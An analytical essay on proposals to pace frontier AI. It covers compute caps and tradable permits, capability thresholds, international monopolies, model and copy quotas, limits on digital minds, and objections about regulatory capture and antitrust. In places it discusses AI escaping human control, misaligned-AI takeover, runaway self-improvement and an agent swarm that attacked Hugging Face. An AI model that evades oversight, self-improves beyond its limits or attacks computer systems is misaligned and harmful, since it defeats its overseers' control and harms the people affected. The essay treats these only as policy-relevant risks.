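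The fifth principle gives the agency a broader power. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei prefers blocking individual models to capping compute. The agency would set capability levels and specify the safeguards each one required. It could block a model that passed a level without the required safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Unlike a cap on compute, this approach might treat two companies with equally capable models differently, rewarding the one that had invested more in safety.

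This works only if the agency can measure both capabilities and safeguards. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. MIRI's proposed ban rests on the same doubt. Amodei answers that AI can be built safely if developers are careful enough, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi points out that Amodei's essay asserts this more than it argues for it.

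### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI also proposed limits that month. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on common measures of AI progress and on how much their monitoring of models must improve before they cross each threshold. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded on this in a statement on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, and by other tests. To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show they could still reliably monitor what their models did.

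Amodei's rules would let a model proceed once its safeguards were adequate, but Altman and Brockman also want a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it was too far beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

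OpenAI's case for common standards comes partly from its pause in September, which it says hurt its competitive position. A company that slows down alone cannot know whether its rivals are doing the same. But Pachocki, Altman and Brockman did not give a number for any threshold or say who would enforce it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the statement relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. The statement commits OpenAI to publishing its perplexity figures but would not oblige any company to hold back a model.

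### Companies that set their own limits

Critics object that companies would decide for themselves how fast to go. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when the company had planned to start training its next model, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, since it applies to capabilities research but not to safety research, and the company decides which is which. Hatheway (2026) had already argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* in May, after Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its cyber risks, that even if the decision was responsible, the public's safety should not depend on which executive happens to be in charge.

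Amodei largely agrees. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk. A law would bind companies that refused to cooperate and protect a cautious company from falling behind a reckless one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime only because legislation takes time.

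The reply is convincing only if the law gives the authority real power, and Anthropic's lobbying raises doubts about that. In October 2026 the press reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* gives the threshold as a risk of $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or injured. Tech Trenches adds that the danger had to be imminent and that the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the draft represented its June framework, and later promised to revise the part on state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's second essay but expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong legislation in practice.

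Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes a California legislator's warning that evaluators can have a conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies they assess. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative. The June framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning them to companies at random in high-stakes cases. California has passed laws to set standards for evaluators and register them.

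Members of Congress disagree about whether the evaluators should be private. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to hire private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. This requirement would cover developers with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. The bill also provides for emergency restrictions if a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models, according to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Government review would remove the conflict of interest, but the agency would need expertise that is now mostly inside the companies. The federal body that tests AI models has so far worked through voluntary agreements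 with developers, and Trump's executive order of June 2026 also relies on cooperation. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), the order asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release.

A binding law would need either the president's support or enough votes to override a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, since concern about AI is similar in both parties. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin considers that hard to reach at the current level of concern without weakening the rules so much that they do little.

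## The case for limiting compute growth and selling permits

Amodei and Altman both want someone to judge each new model before its developer goes further. A different proposal would let the world's total compute grow only at an agreed rate and leave a market to decide who gets it. The most detailed version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this policy, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. Its authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which accompanies an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

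### Plan A's growth cap

In the scenario, the two governments pause the training of new models, then let it resume under a ceiling on capabilities that they raise jointly. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. The growth cap deals with what such models could do to the economy. AI systems that can run factories could build robots and chips, which would help build more factories.

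In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, warns that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America would gain a ninefold economic advantage within ten years and could easily crush its rival. He adds that someone could turn new medical technology into biological weapons if nobody was watching.

The countries in the agreement therefore confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all of them can monitor. They let the production of compute and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. Companies need permits for their share. Governments auction these permits, as Buteau notes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, and companies can then trade them. Consumer chips are exempt at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments might have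 to include them if production were on course to reach about twice its current level.

In the scenario, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents of compute. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. These figures are hypothetical, and the compute cap is about 100 times the likely world stock at the end of 2026.

Fourfold growth is faster than the current rate. The table compares Plan A's limit with the latest yearly growth in computing capacity, starting from that stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents.

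| Growth per year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (recent rate) | 340 million (7 times) | 5.9 billion (119 times) |
| Fourfold (Plan A's limit) | 800 million (16 times) | 51 billion (1,024 times) |

The cap would therefore restrict nobody at present, and would matter only if automated industry could otherwise grow even faster. Growth in the scenario also slows later in the decade. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes a supplement in which the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but only 1.3-fold to twofold a year after that.

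In the scenario, the American government pays out most of the permit fees to all adults as a "citizen's dividend". Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes a starting figure of $45,000 per person in 2032, while Alexander gives $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035. The 2032 figures are roughly consistent. If all 80 million robot permits sold for $200,000 each, they would raise $16 trillion, and paying $45,000 to some 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, so most people depend on this income.

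In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) offer a reason to fund a dividend from compute and robots. In their model, once AI can do every essential task, the hardware it runs on becomes the scarce resource, and nearly all income comes from it. Only policies that spread ownership of that hardware, or the income from it, can then reduce inequality.

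### How trading lowers the cost of a cap

Suppose two companies each want to run 100,000 H100-equivalents, and an authority caps the total at 120,000. Each H100-equivalent is worth $10,000 a year to company A and $30,000 to company B. The authority gives each company 60,000 one-year permits.

If the companies cannot trade, each has to do without 40,000 H100-equivalents. A loses $400 million and B loses $1.2 billion, or $1.6 billion together. If they can trade, B buys 40,000 permits from A, so B runs everything it wanted and A runs 20,000. The total is still 120,000, but the lost value halves to $800 million because only the less valuable work stops. At a price of $20,000 per permit, each company is $400 million better off than without trade. The authority does not need to find out what compute is worth to either company.

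An auction would put the same chips to the same uses. The price would settle at $10,000 per permit, because B wants only 100,000 permits and A will pay at most $10,000 each for the rest. The public would receive $1.2 billion, which the companies would keep if permits were free. Free permits make a cap easier for existing companies to accept, but allocating them by past use gives the most to the companies that are already largest.

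Trading permits works less well for AI than for carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the highest bidder for compute may be the company building the most dangerous system. Permits don't prevent this, so Plan A also needs its ceiling on capabilities.

### A cap on inference alone

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for different reasons. They want AI to use less energy, and they want academics and small companies to be able to compete with the largest companies. They would cap only inference, because they fear that a cap on all AI development would damage research. Inference alone still uses a lot of compute. They estimate that OpenAI, answering 2.5 billion prompts a day, was using about 10^27 FLOP a year, roughly what a leading training run would take.

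The authority would set each company's free energy allowances by multiplying the amount of computing it does by a benchmark for the energy each operation should need. It could then adjust the result, for example to reward clean power. Suppose two companies each receive 100 allowances for 100 units of computing. If one needs only 0.8 allowances per unit, it can do all its work and sell the remaining 20. The other, which needs 1.25 per unit, must buy 25 more or cut its computing to 80 units. A small but efficient company could earn money by selling allowances while it grew.

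This system would reward efficiency but only loosely limit total compute. A company that does more computing qualifies for more allowances later, and better chips get more operations out of each allowance. Bornstein and Bedi welcome such gains, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found cheaper ways to train and run models when American export controls limited its access to chips. But the example also suggests that companies can partly make up for a shortage of compute, which is a concern for anyone who wants to hold back dangerous capabilities.

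Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies would use less compute under their system. In their model, a company's optimal amount of inference falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), where a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of a permit for one operation, and k describes how quickly results improve with more compute. If k is 1 and the permit costs as much as the operation itself, the company uses about 29% less. The model takes the permit price as given and the formula doesn't include the size of the cap, so a tax of b on each operation would have the same effect.

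### When a cap is better than a tax

Taxes on AI use already have supporters. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research into "token taxes", surcharges on inference that governments would collect at the point of sale. Irwin, Wu and Barez mainly worry that automation will erode tax revenue and living standards, so the taxes do not aim for any particular total amount of AI use.

If an authority knew exactly how companies would respond, it could reach the same total compute with a tax or a cap. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows which is better when the authority is unsure how much restraint will cost. In a simple version, companies give up an amount of compute r. Giving up one more unit costs them c₀ + c·r + u and avoids harm worth h₀ − h·r.

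- c₀ and h₀ are the cost and the avoided harm for the first unit given up, before any surprise.
- c is how steeply the cost of restraint rises as companies give up more.
- h is how steeply the harm from each extra unit rises as companies use more compute.
- u is a surprise in the cost, which companies know and the authority does not. It averages zero and has variance σ².

If the authority sets the tax or the cap as well as it can in advance, the average advantage of the tax is

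Δ = σ²(c − h) / (2c²)

The tax is better if c is larger than h, and the cap is better if h is larger than c.

In a numerical example, r is the amount of compute companies give up, in millions of H100-equivalents, and costs and harms are in thousands of dollars per H100-equivalent. Giving up the next unit costs 10 + r + u and avoids harm of 50 − 3r, where u is equally likely to be +4 or −4. On average the two are equal when r is 10, so the authority can either set a cap that makes companies give up 10 million H100-equivalents or charge a tax of $20,000 on each one they use.

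Under the tax, companies give up compute only while this costs them less than $20,000 per H100-equivalent. If restraint is expensive (u = +4), they give up 6 million instead of 10 million. Using the other 4 million saves them $88 billion but does $104 billion of harm, so the tax leaves society $16 billion worse off than the cap. If restraint is cheap, they give up 14 million, which is too much, and the loss is again $16 billion. The formula gives the same answer, since 16 × (1 − 3) / 2 = −16. But if each H100-equivalent did $20,000 of harm regardless of the total number, h would be zero and the tax would beat the cap by $8 billion.

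To prefer a cap to a tax, one must believe that the danger from AI rises sharply beyond some level of compute, and that the authority knows roughly where that level is. Believing that AI could do enormous harm is not enough, because if the next chip is always too dangerous, the right policy is a ban, which a high enough tax could also achieve.

Suppose a catastrophe will happen once the world's stock passes a certain point, but that point is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 million and 1.1 billion H100-equivalents. Each additional million in that range adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so the expected harm of one more chip is constant, h is zero, and the formula favours a tax. If researchers could narrow the range to between 500 and 550 million, a cap just below 500 million would be much better than a tax. MIRI's comparison with a car approaching a cliff in fog is a good argument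 for slowing down, but greater uncertainty about where the cliff is weakens the case for a cap over a tax.

The speed of growth is a better argument for a cap. A year's carbon emissions add little to what is already in the atmosphere, so a government has time to correct a carbon tax that is too low. But if the stock of chips grows fourfold in a year, three quarters of the chips at the end of that year are new. If a tax on compute were too low, the stock could grow well past a dangerous level before anyone corrected the tax.

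### Disputes over the growth rate

Some critics of Plan A do not want to slow AI at all. Zvi's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports, unsympathetically, Maxwell Tabarrok's view that events have discredited the idea of slowing AI to buy time. Alexander replies that progress under Plan A would still be faster than such critics expect without a slowdown, with a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050. Annual economic growth in the scenario reaches about 85% by 2032–33.

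That reply depends on the forecast. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the plan, expects AI to change the economy much more slowly. If he is right, the cap might never restrict anyone, but permits would then be nearly worthless and could not pay for the dividend. Zvi thinks slower growth would leave most of the plan's recommendations intact. He also says that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should reject Plan A, and Alexander agrees that his own view would be wrong if superintelligence were not coming soon.

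Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, worries instead that the cap allows too much growth. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed, a process that would have taken a year before this growth could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

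To address this, *AI 2040 Plan A* proposes making the growth reversible. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if the agreement broke down. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen, another co-author, accepts that adding data centres makes sense only if this threat is reliable, inspections work, and rapid growth brings large benefits. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat, since it would have to sacrifice most of its own automated economy as well.

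Davidson leans towards freezing hardware at first and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but few would agree to destroy chips they already had. The authors prefer growth in compute because new methods are information, which spreads easily to secret projects. He concedes that larger models may also be safer, because they can do more of their reasoning in text that people can read.

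### Dividing the cap among countries

No simple rule for dividing the cap suits both the United States and China. Shares based on what each country already has would preserve America's lead in compute but also China's lead in robots. Equal shares per person would reduce both leads and give China about four times as much compute as the United States.

Zvi cites a commentator called Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with the United States but would never accept an agreement that kept America ahead. If so, Zvi thinks a deal is probably impossible, because no American government would concede equality without getting a lot in return. He adds that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them. The authors expect China to accept because it would otherwise fall further behind, so even a slower race would improve its position.

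According to Forethought, the scenario would cut the United States' share of the world's compute from 80% before the agreement to 35% in 2040 and raise China's from 8% to 20%. Because the total grows about ten-thousandfold, the United States would end up with more than 4,000 times as much compute as before, but its lead over China would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one. Davidson worries that China, which would also have access to everyone's published methods, could then win a renewed race. He still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

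## The case for limiting the number of AI systems or developers

Plan A would cap compute and robots but set no limit on how many companies develop AI or how many models they make. An authority could directly limit how many organisations develop frontier AI (perhaps to one or a few), how many frontier models exist, or how many copies of them run at once. Limiting one of these numbers would not limit the others, since a sole developer could release fifty models and a single model could run as millions of copies.

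### A single international developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one international body a monopoly on advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Member countries would ban all other training above 10^24 FLOP and make cloud providers block larger runs. MIRI later set its ceiling at the same level, but its plan has no central laboratory to keep building more capable general systems.

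The consortium would start with models about as capable as the largest at the time, such as GPT-4. It would try to build equally capable versions that people could understand and prove safe, and only then make them slowly more capable. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medical treatments. The laboratory would have no connection to the internet, and staff who revealed secrets could go to prison.

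The main argument for a monopoly is that safer designs will probably be less capable at first, so a company that adopts them may lose to one that does not. A sole developer can accept the lower capability. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence yet for the safer designs they have in mind. They also warn that if the developer found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model and the method leaked, it could make the largest models much more powerful. Because one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than several trying different approaches, they also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

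The exemption for the consortium is harder to defend. If nobody knows how to control a system above the threshold, an international laboratory does not either. A monopoly makes sense if the danger comes mostly from haste and poor security, which a careful sole developer could avoid. Someone who thinks the basic science of control is missing has more reason to prefer a ban without exceptions.

Some plans limit the central laboratory too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Bilge that would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP. The laboratory's own models would be capped at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than was used to train GPT-4.

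### An allied project

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads that programme, a private contractor runs it, and allies help pay for it in return for access. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage.

The partnership would begin with a pilot, without banning anyone else. Its members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would build larger clusters. Chipmakers might later sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership for a time, and the remaining private and national projects would join it.

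Belfield compares this plan with private and national projects on seven criteria. In his judgement, it ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. He argues partly that frontier training could become too expensive for almost any company. In late 2026, however, companies were still financing the largest data centres, so they had less need of governments as partners.

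### Whether one project would slow the race

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western developers merged. They would have less reason to hurry once they stopped competing with each other. But regulation could also slow separate companies, and rivals have an incentive to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research.

The effect on China is uncertain. The West could gain a larger lead by pooling its chips in a single project, and use that lead to pause at a dangerous moment. China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal model weights. A government that set up the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target.

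Forethought concludes, with little confidence, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, but acknowledges that a large enough risk could outweigh its concern about power.

A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively supports a monopoly if several democracies control it. The proposal is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights and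 could shut down the project's data centres.

This plan would reduce the number of developers but increase the size of training runs. The project would train models perhaps three or ten times larger than companies otherwise would, to get far enough ahead to slow down later. The note accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result. Anyone who wants to limit developers as a way to limit compute would therefore need a separate cap on compute. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also includes a proposal for a narrower monopoly, which would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, if that proves technically possible.

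### How many frontier models there will be

An authority could instead set a quota of, say, ten new frontier models a year, whoever made them. Evaluators would then have fewer systems to test and could test each more thoroughly. Amodei's proposed waiting period would have a similar effect within each company.

Any quota depends on how many models would exist without it. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They estimated that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, based on how it was divided from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of the compute, and models in the next factor of ten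 used about 9%. Because the size of the largest run is uncertain, they varied its share of the total, mostly between 5% and 50%, over 1,000 simulations.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

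Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got a similar result, about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its more extreme scenarios gave about 10 and 80.

The available counts are close to the forecast. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the latest from mid-2025, which is about halfway between Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of 2024 (23) and the end of 2025 (45). Another 22 models may have crossed the threshold. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Both forecasts use a database of notable models that omits many smaller ones, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

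A quota with a fixed threshold would soon cover models far behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning also counted models relative to the largest one so far, and found that about 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of it through 2028. If the threshold rose with the frontier, a quota of ten a year would therefore be a real but moderate restriction.

The authority would also need a rule for counting variants. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Under that rule, a developer could turn one permitted model into many products with different abilities. If every variant counted separately, the quota would cover a huge number of minor changes.

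### Why copies are hard to count

Limits on the number of developers or models do not restrict how many copies of a model can run, so an authority worried about swarms like the one that attacked Hugging Face might want to cap running copies directly.

A limit on the number of AI systems would first have to define what counts as a copy. A data centre usually loads one set of a model's weights onto a group of chips, which then work on many tasks at once. Each task can have its own agent with its own instructions and memory, and some agents exist for only a few seconds.

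If each agent counts as a copy, a rough estimate is

copies per chip = S / (2 × N × r)

where S is the number of useful operations the chip performs per second, N the number of parameters active for each token, and r the number of tokens each copy produces per second.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, one of the models on Epoch AI's list, has 405 billion parameters, so each token needs about 8 × 10^11 operations. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier training example, it can produce about 490 tokens per second, enough for about ten agents that each produce 50 tokens per second. The model is too big for one H100's memory, so ten is an average across a group of chips. Memory also tends to slow text generation, and at a quarter of the assumed speed each chip would support only two or three agents.

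Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. The table uses the lower figure and assumes they all run the same model.

| Assumptions | Agents per H100 | Agents worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters, a quarter of the assumed speed | 2.5 | 30 million |
| 405 billion parameters, full assumed speed | 10 | 120 million |
| 40 billion active parameters, full assumed speed | 100 | 1.2 billion |

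The formula does not include the number of models. If the world had ten models of the same size and an authority banned nine, the chips could run just as many agents with the tenth. Halving the number of chips would halve the maximum number of agents.

Companies would easily get around a cap on copies by running fewer, faster agents. One agent that produces 200 tokens per second can do as much as four that each produce 50. A cap on the chips used for inference would avoid this problem, but it would limit compute rather than the number of copies.

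### Limits on the reproduction of digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give a different reason to limit copies of digital minds, which are AI systems with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to make their own decisions. Software can be copied as fast as hardware becomes available, so their population could grow as much within years as a human population does in centuries. Someone has a reason to create a new mind as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

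If this continued, wages would fall towards the cost of running one more digital mind, which might be too little for a human to live on. A basic income would not help much if digital minds qualified for it too. If 2.7 billion digital minds shared Plan A's dividend equally with America's 270 million adults, each payment would fall from $45,000 to about $4,000, which a human could not live on, though a digital mind might live well on it.

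Elections would have a similar problem, since anyone with enough hardware could create a majority of voters. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively concludes that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the one-person, one-vote rule or regulate the creation of such minds.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who wanted to create a digital mind might have to deposit enough money to meet its needs, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. Someone who copied themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. They test whether such rules are fair by asking whether people would accept them for humans. If parents could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict this, because otherwise welfare systems would soon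 go bankrupt. Some states have restricted even ordinary births. A limit on digital minds could therefore be a response to how fast they reproduce, without treating machines as inferior.

### The interests of the minds themselves

Digital minds might still have good reason to object. A similar limit on humans would infringe their freedom to have children, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether special privileges for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. On some moral views, creating good new lives is also very important, so a strict cap could prevent an enormous amount of well-being. On other views, there is no duty to create new people, however happy they would be, but it could still be wrong to enforce a cap by deleting existing minds that want to continue.

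**Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)** points out that the paper it discusses conflates two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. A single mind might benefit far more from resources than any human does, or many ordinary minds might outweigh humans collectively, and a limit on the number of minds addresses only the second possibility.

Concern for digital minds can also be a reason for limits. Bostrom and Shulman worry that companies would create minds with bad lives, or copy one unusually compliant mind until it formed an exploited underclass. They do not think the minds' consent would protect them enough, because a developer could design them to consent. To enforce rules against such treatment, inspectors would have to monitor privately owned computers.

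Shulman and Bostrom would prefer an arrangement in which both humans and digital minds do well. They expect digital minds to create so much wealth that humans could prosper with 0.01% of all resources while digital minds had the rest. If the law could reliably protect that share, there would be less need to limit the number of digital minds, but the protection would have to last even when humans were a tiny minority.

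Bostrom and Shulman say it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree. The safety and wage arguments for limiting copies do not depend on this, because agents that feel nothing can still attack a company's computers, and cheap digital workers would still push down wages. The problems with basic income and voting arise only if AI systems have a right to benefits and votes. If they have no moral status, a government can refuse them both without wronging anyone. If they do, it may be fairer to limit their number than to create billions and deny them rights.

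## The case against central limits

Every plan described so far would let an authority deny someone compute or permission to use it. Some opponents of these plans think the danger from AI is imaginary. Others take the danger seriously. Some of them expect the authority to make bad decisions, protect the largest companies or abuse its power, and some think governments should work instead on making society harder to damage.

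### What an authority cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that a central planner cannot find the best uses for an economy's resources, because nobody can gather the necessary knowledge in one place. Much of that knowledge concerns temporary local circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey it, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in important ways.

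Prices let people coordinate without a planner. When a source of tin disappears, the price rises and thousands of users buy less of it, though hardly any of them know the cause.

An agency that allocated compute would lack the knowledge Hayek described. Suppose it has 100,000 H100-equivalents left to allocate, and a hospital, a weather service and a start-up each want all of them. The value of each project depends on details that only the applicant knows, and every applicant has a reason to exaggerate. H100-equivalents are also an incomplete measure, since they leave out memory and the links between chips.

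Supporters of a safety ceiling can reply that it requires much less knowledge than a production plan. The authority has to judge how much compute is dangerous, but not how much it is worth to each user. If the authority sells tradable permits, their price directs compute to the most valuable uses, just as chip prices would if a factory fire had caused the shortage. Market prices also leave out harm to outsiders. A company pays the same rent for chips whether its experiment is safe or reckless, so the market alone would not hold back the reckless one.

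Hayek conceded that when the relevant knowledge is scientific, experts may be best placed to decide, although someone still has to choose the right experts. How much compute is dangerous is a scientific question, but no expert can yet answer it with confidence. The answer would also keep changing as training methods improved, and Hayek thought that planners habitually underestimate change. Exemptions would bring back the allocation problem, because a body that decides which medical models may exceed the ceiling has to compare the value of different projects.

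### Rules that protect the largest laboratories

Hayek described a system between central planning and competition, in which an organised industry does the planning itself, and said that few people like it when they see it. Critics of pacing expect something similar from rules that the leading AI companies help to write.

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule" an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A government can forbid newcomers to compete, which no company can do. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek this protection. He expected industries to prefer it to subsidies, because subsidies would attract newcomers who would take a share. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that federal control over deposit insurance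 had cut the rate of new banks entering the market by 60%.

In October 2026 The American Conservative argued that Amodei's proposals would create an AI cartel. Frontier companies spend enormous sums because a rival might otherwise overtake them, and if they all slowed down together, each could safely spend less. The article compares Amodei's outside evaluators to the published freight rates that railway cartels once lobbied for, which exposed any member that secretly undercut the others. It adds that METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

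Officials and smaller companies have made similar charges. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objects to a small group of companies writing the rules for such an important technology.

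The economist Sam Peltzman, Stigler's former student, thinks the theory goes too far. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his argument that industries often resist regulation at first, as they did with New Deal labour laws and the environmental and safety rules of the 1970s, and gain influence over the regulator later. If he is right, Anthropic's current desire for a law matters less than who will influence the agency ten years after the law passes.

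The AI industry is also split. Aditya Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. He also notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company has captured the government.

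How much a limit protects existing companies depends on its design. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act exempt developers below certain levels of revenue and spending, so a newcomer could grow quite large before either applied. Compliance costs would still burden a company just above those levels more than Google. Peltzman cites the American banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many small banks to close.

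Free permits based on past use would come closest to what Stigler described, since a newcomer would have to buy permits from its competitors. An auction would send that money to the public. Stigler made the same comparison for oil, where a tariff would have restricted imports as the import quotas did, but the treasury would have kept the profits. However, those quotas favoured small refiners, because small companies had more influence in politics than in the market. The smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%. Officials dividing a compute quota might also favour small developers.

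### What antitrust law allows

The cartel charge has a legal side, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", meaning they condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

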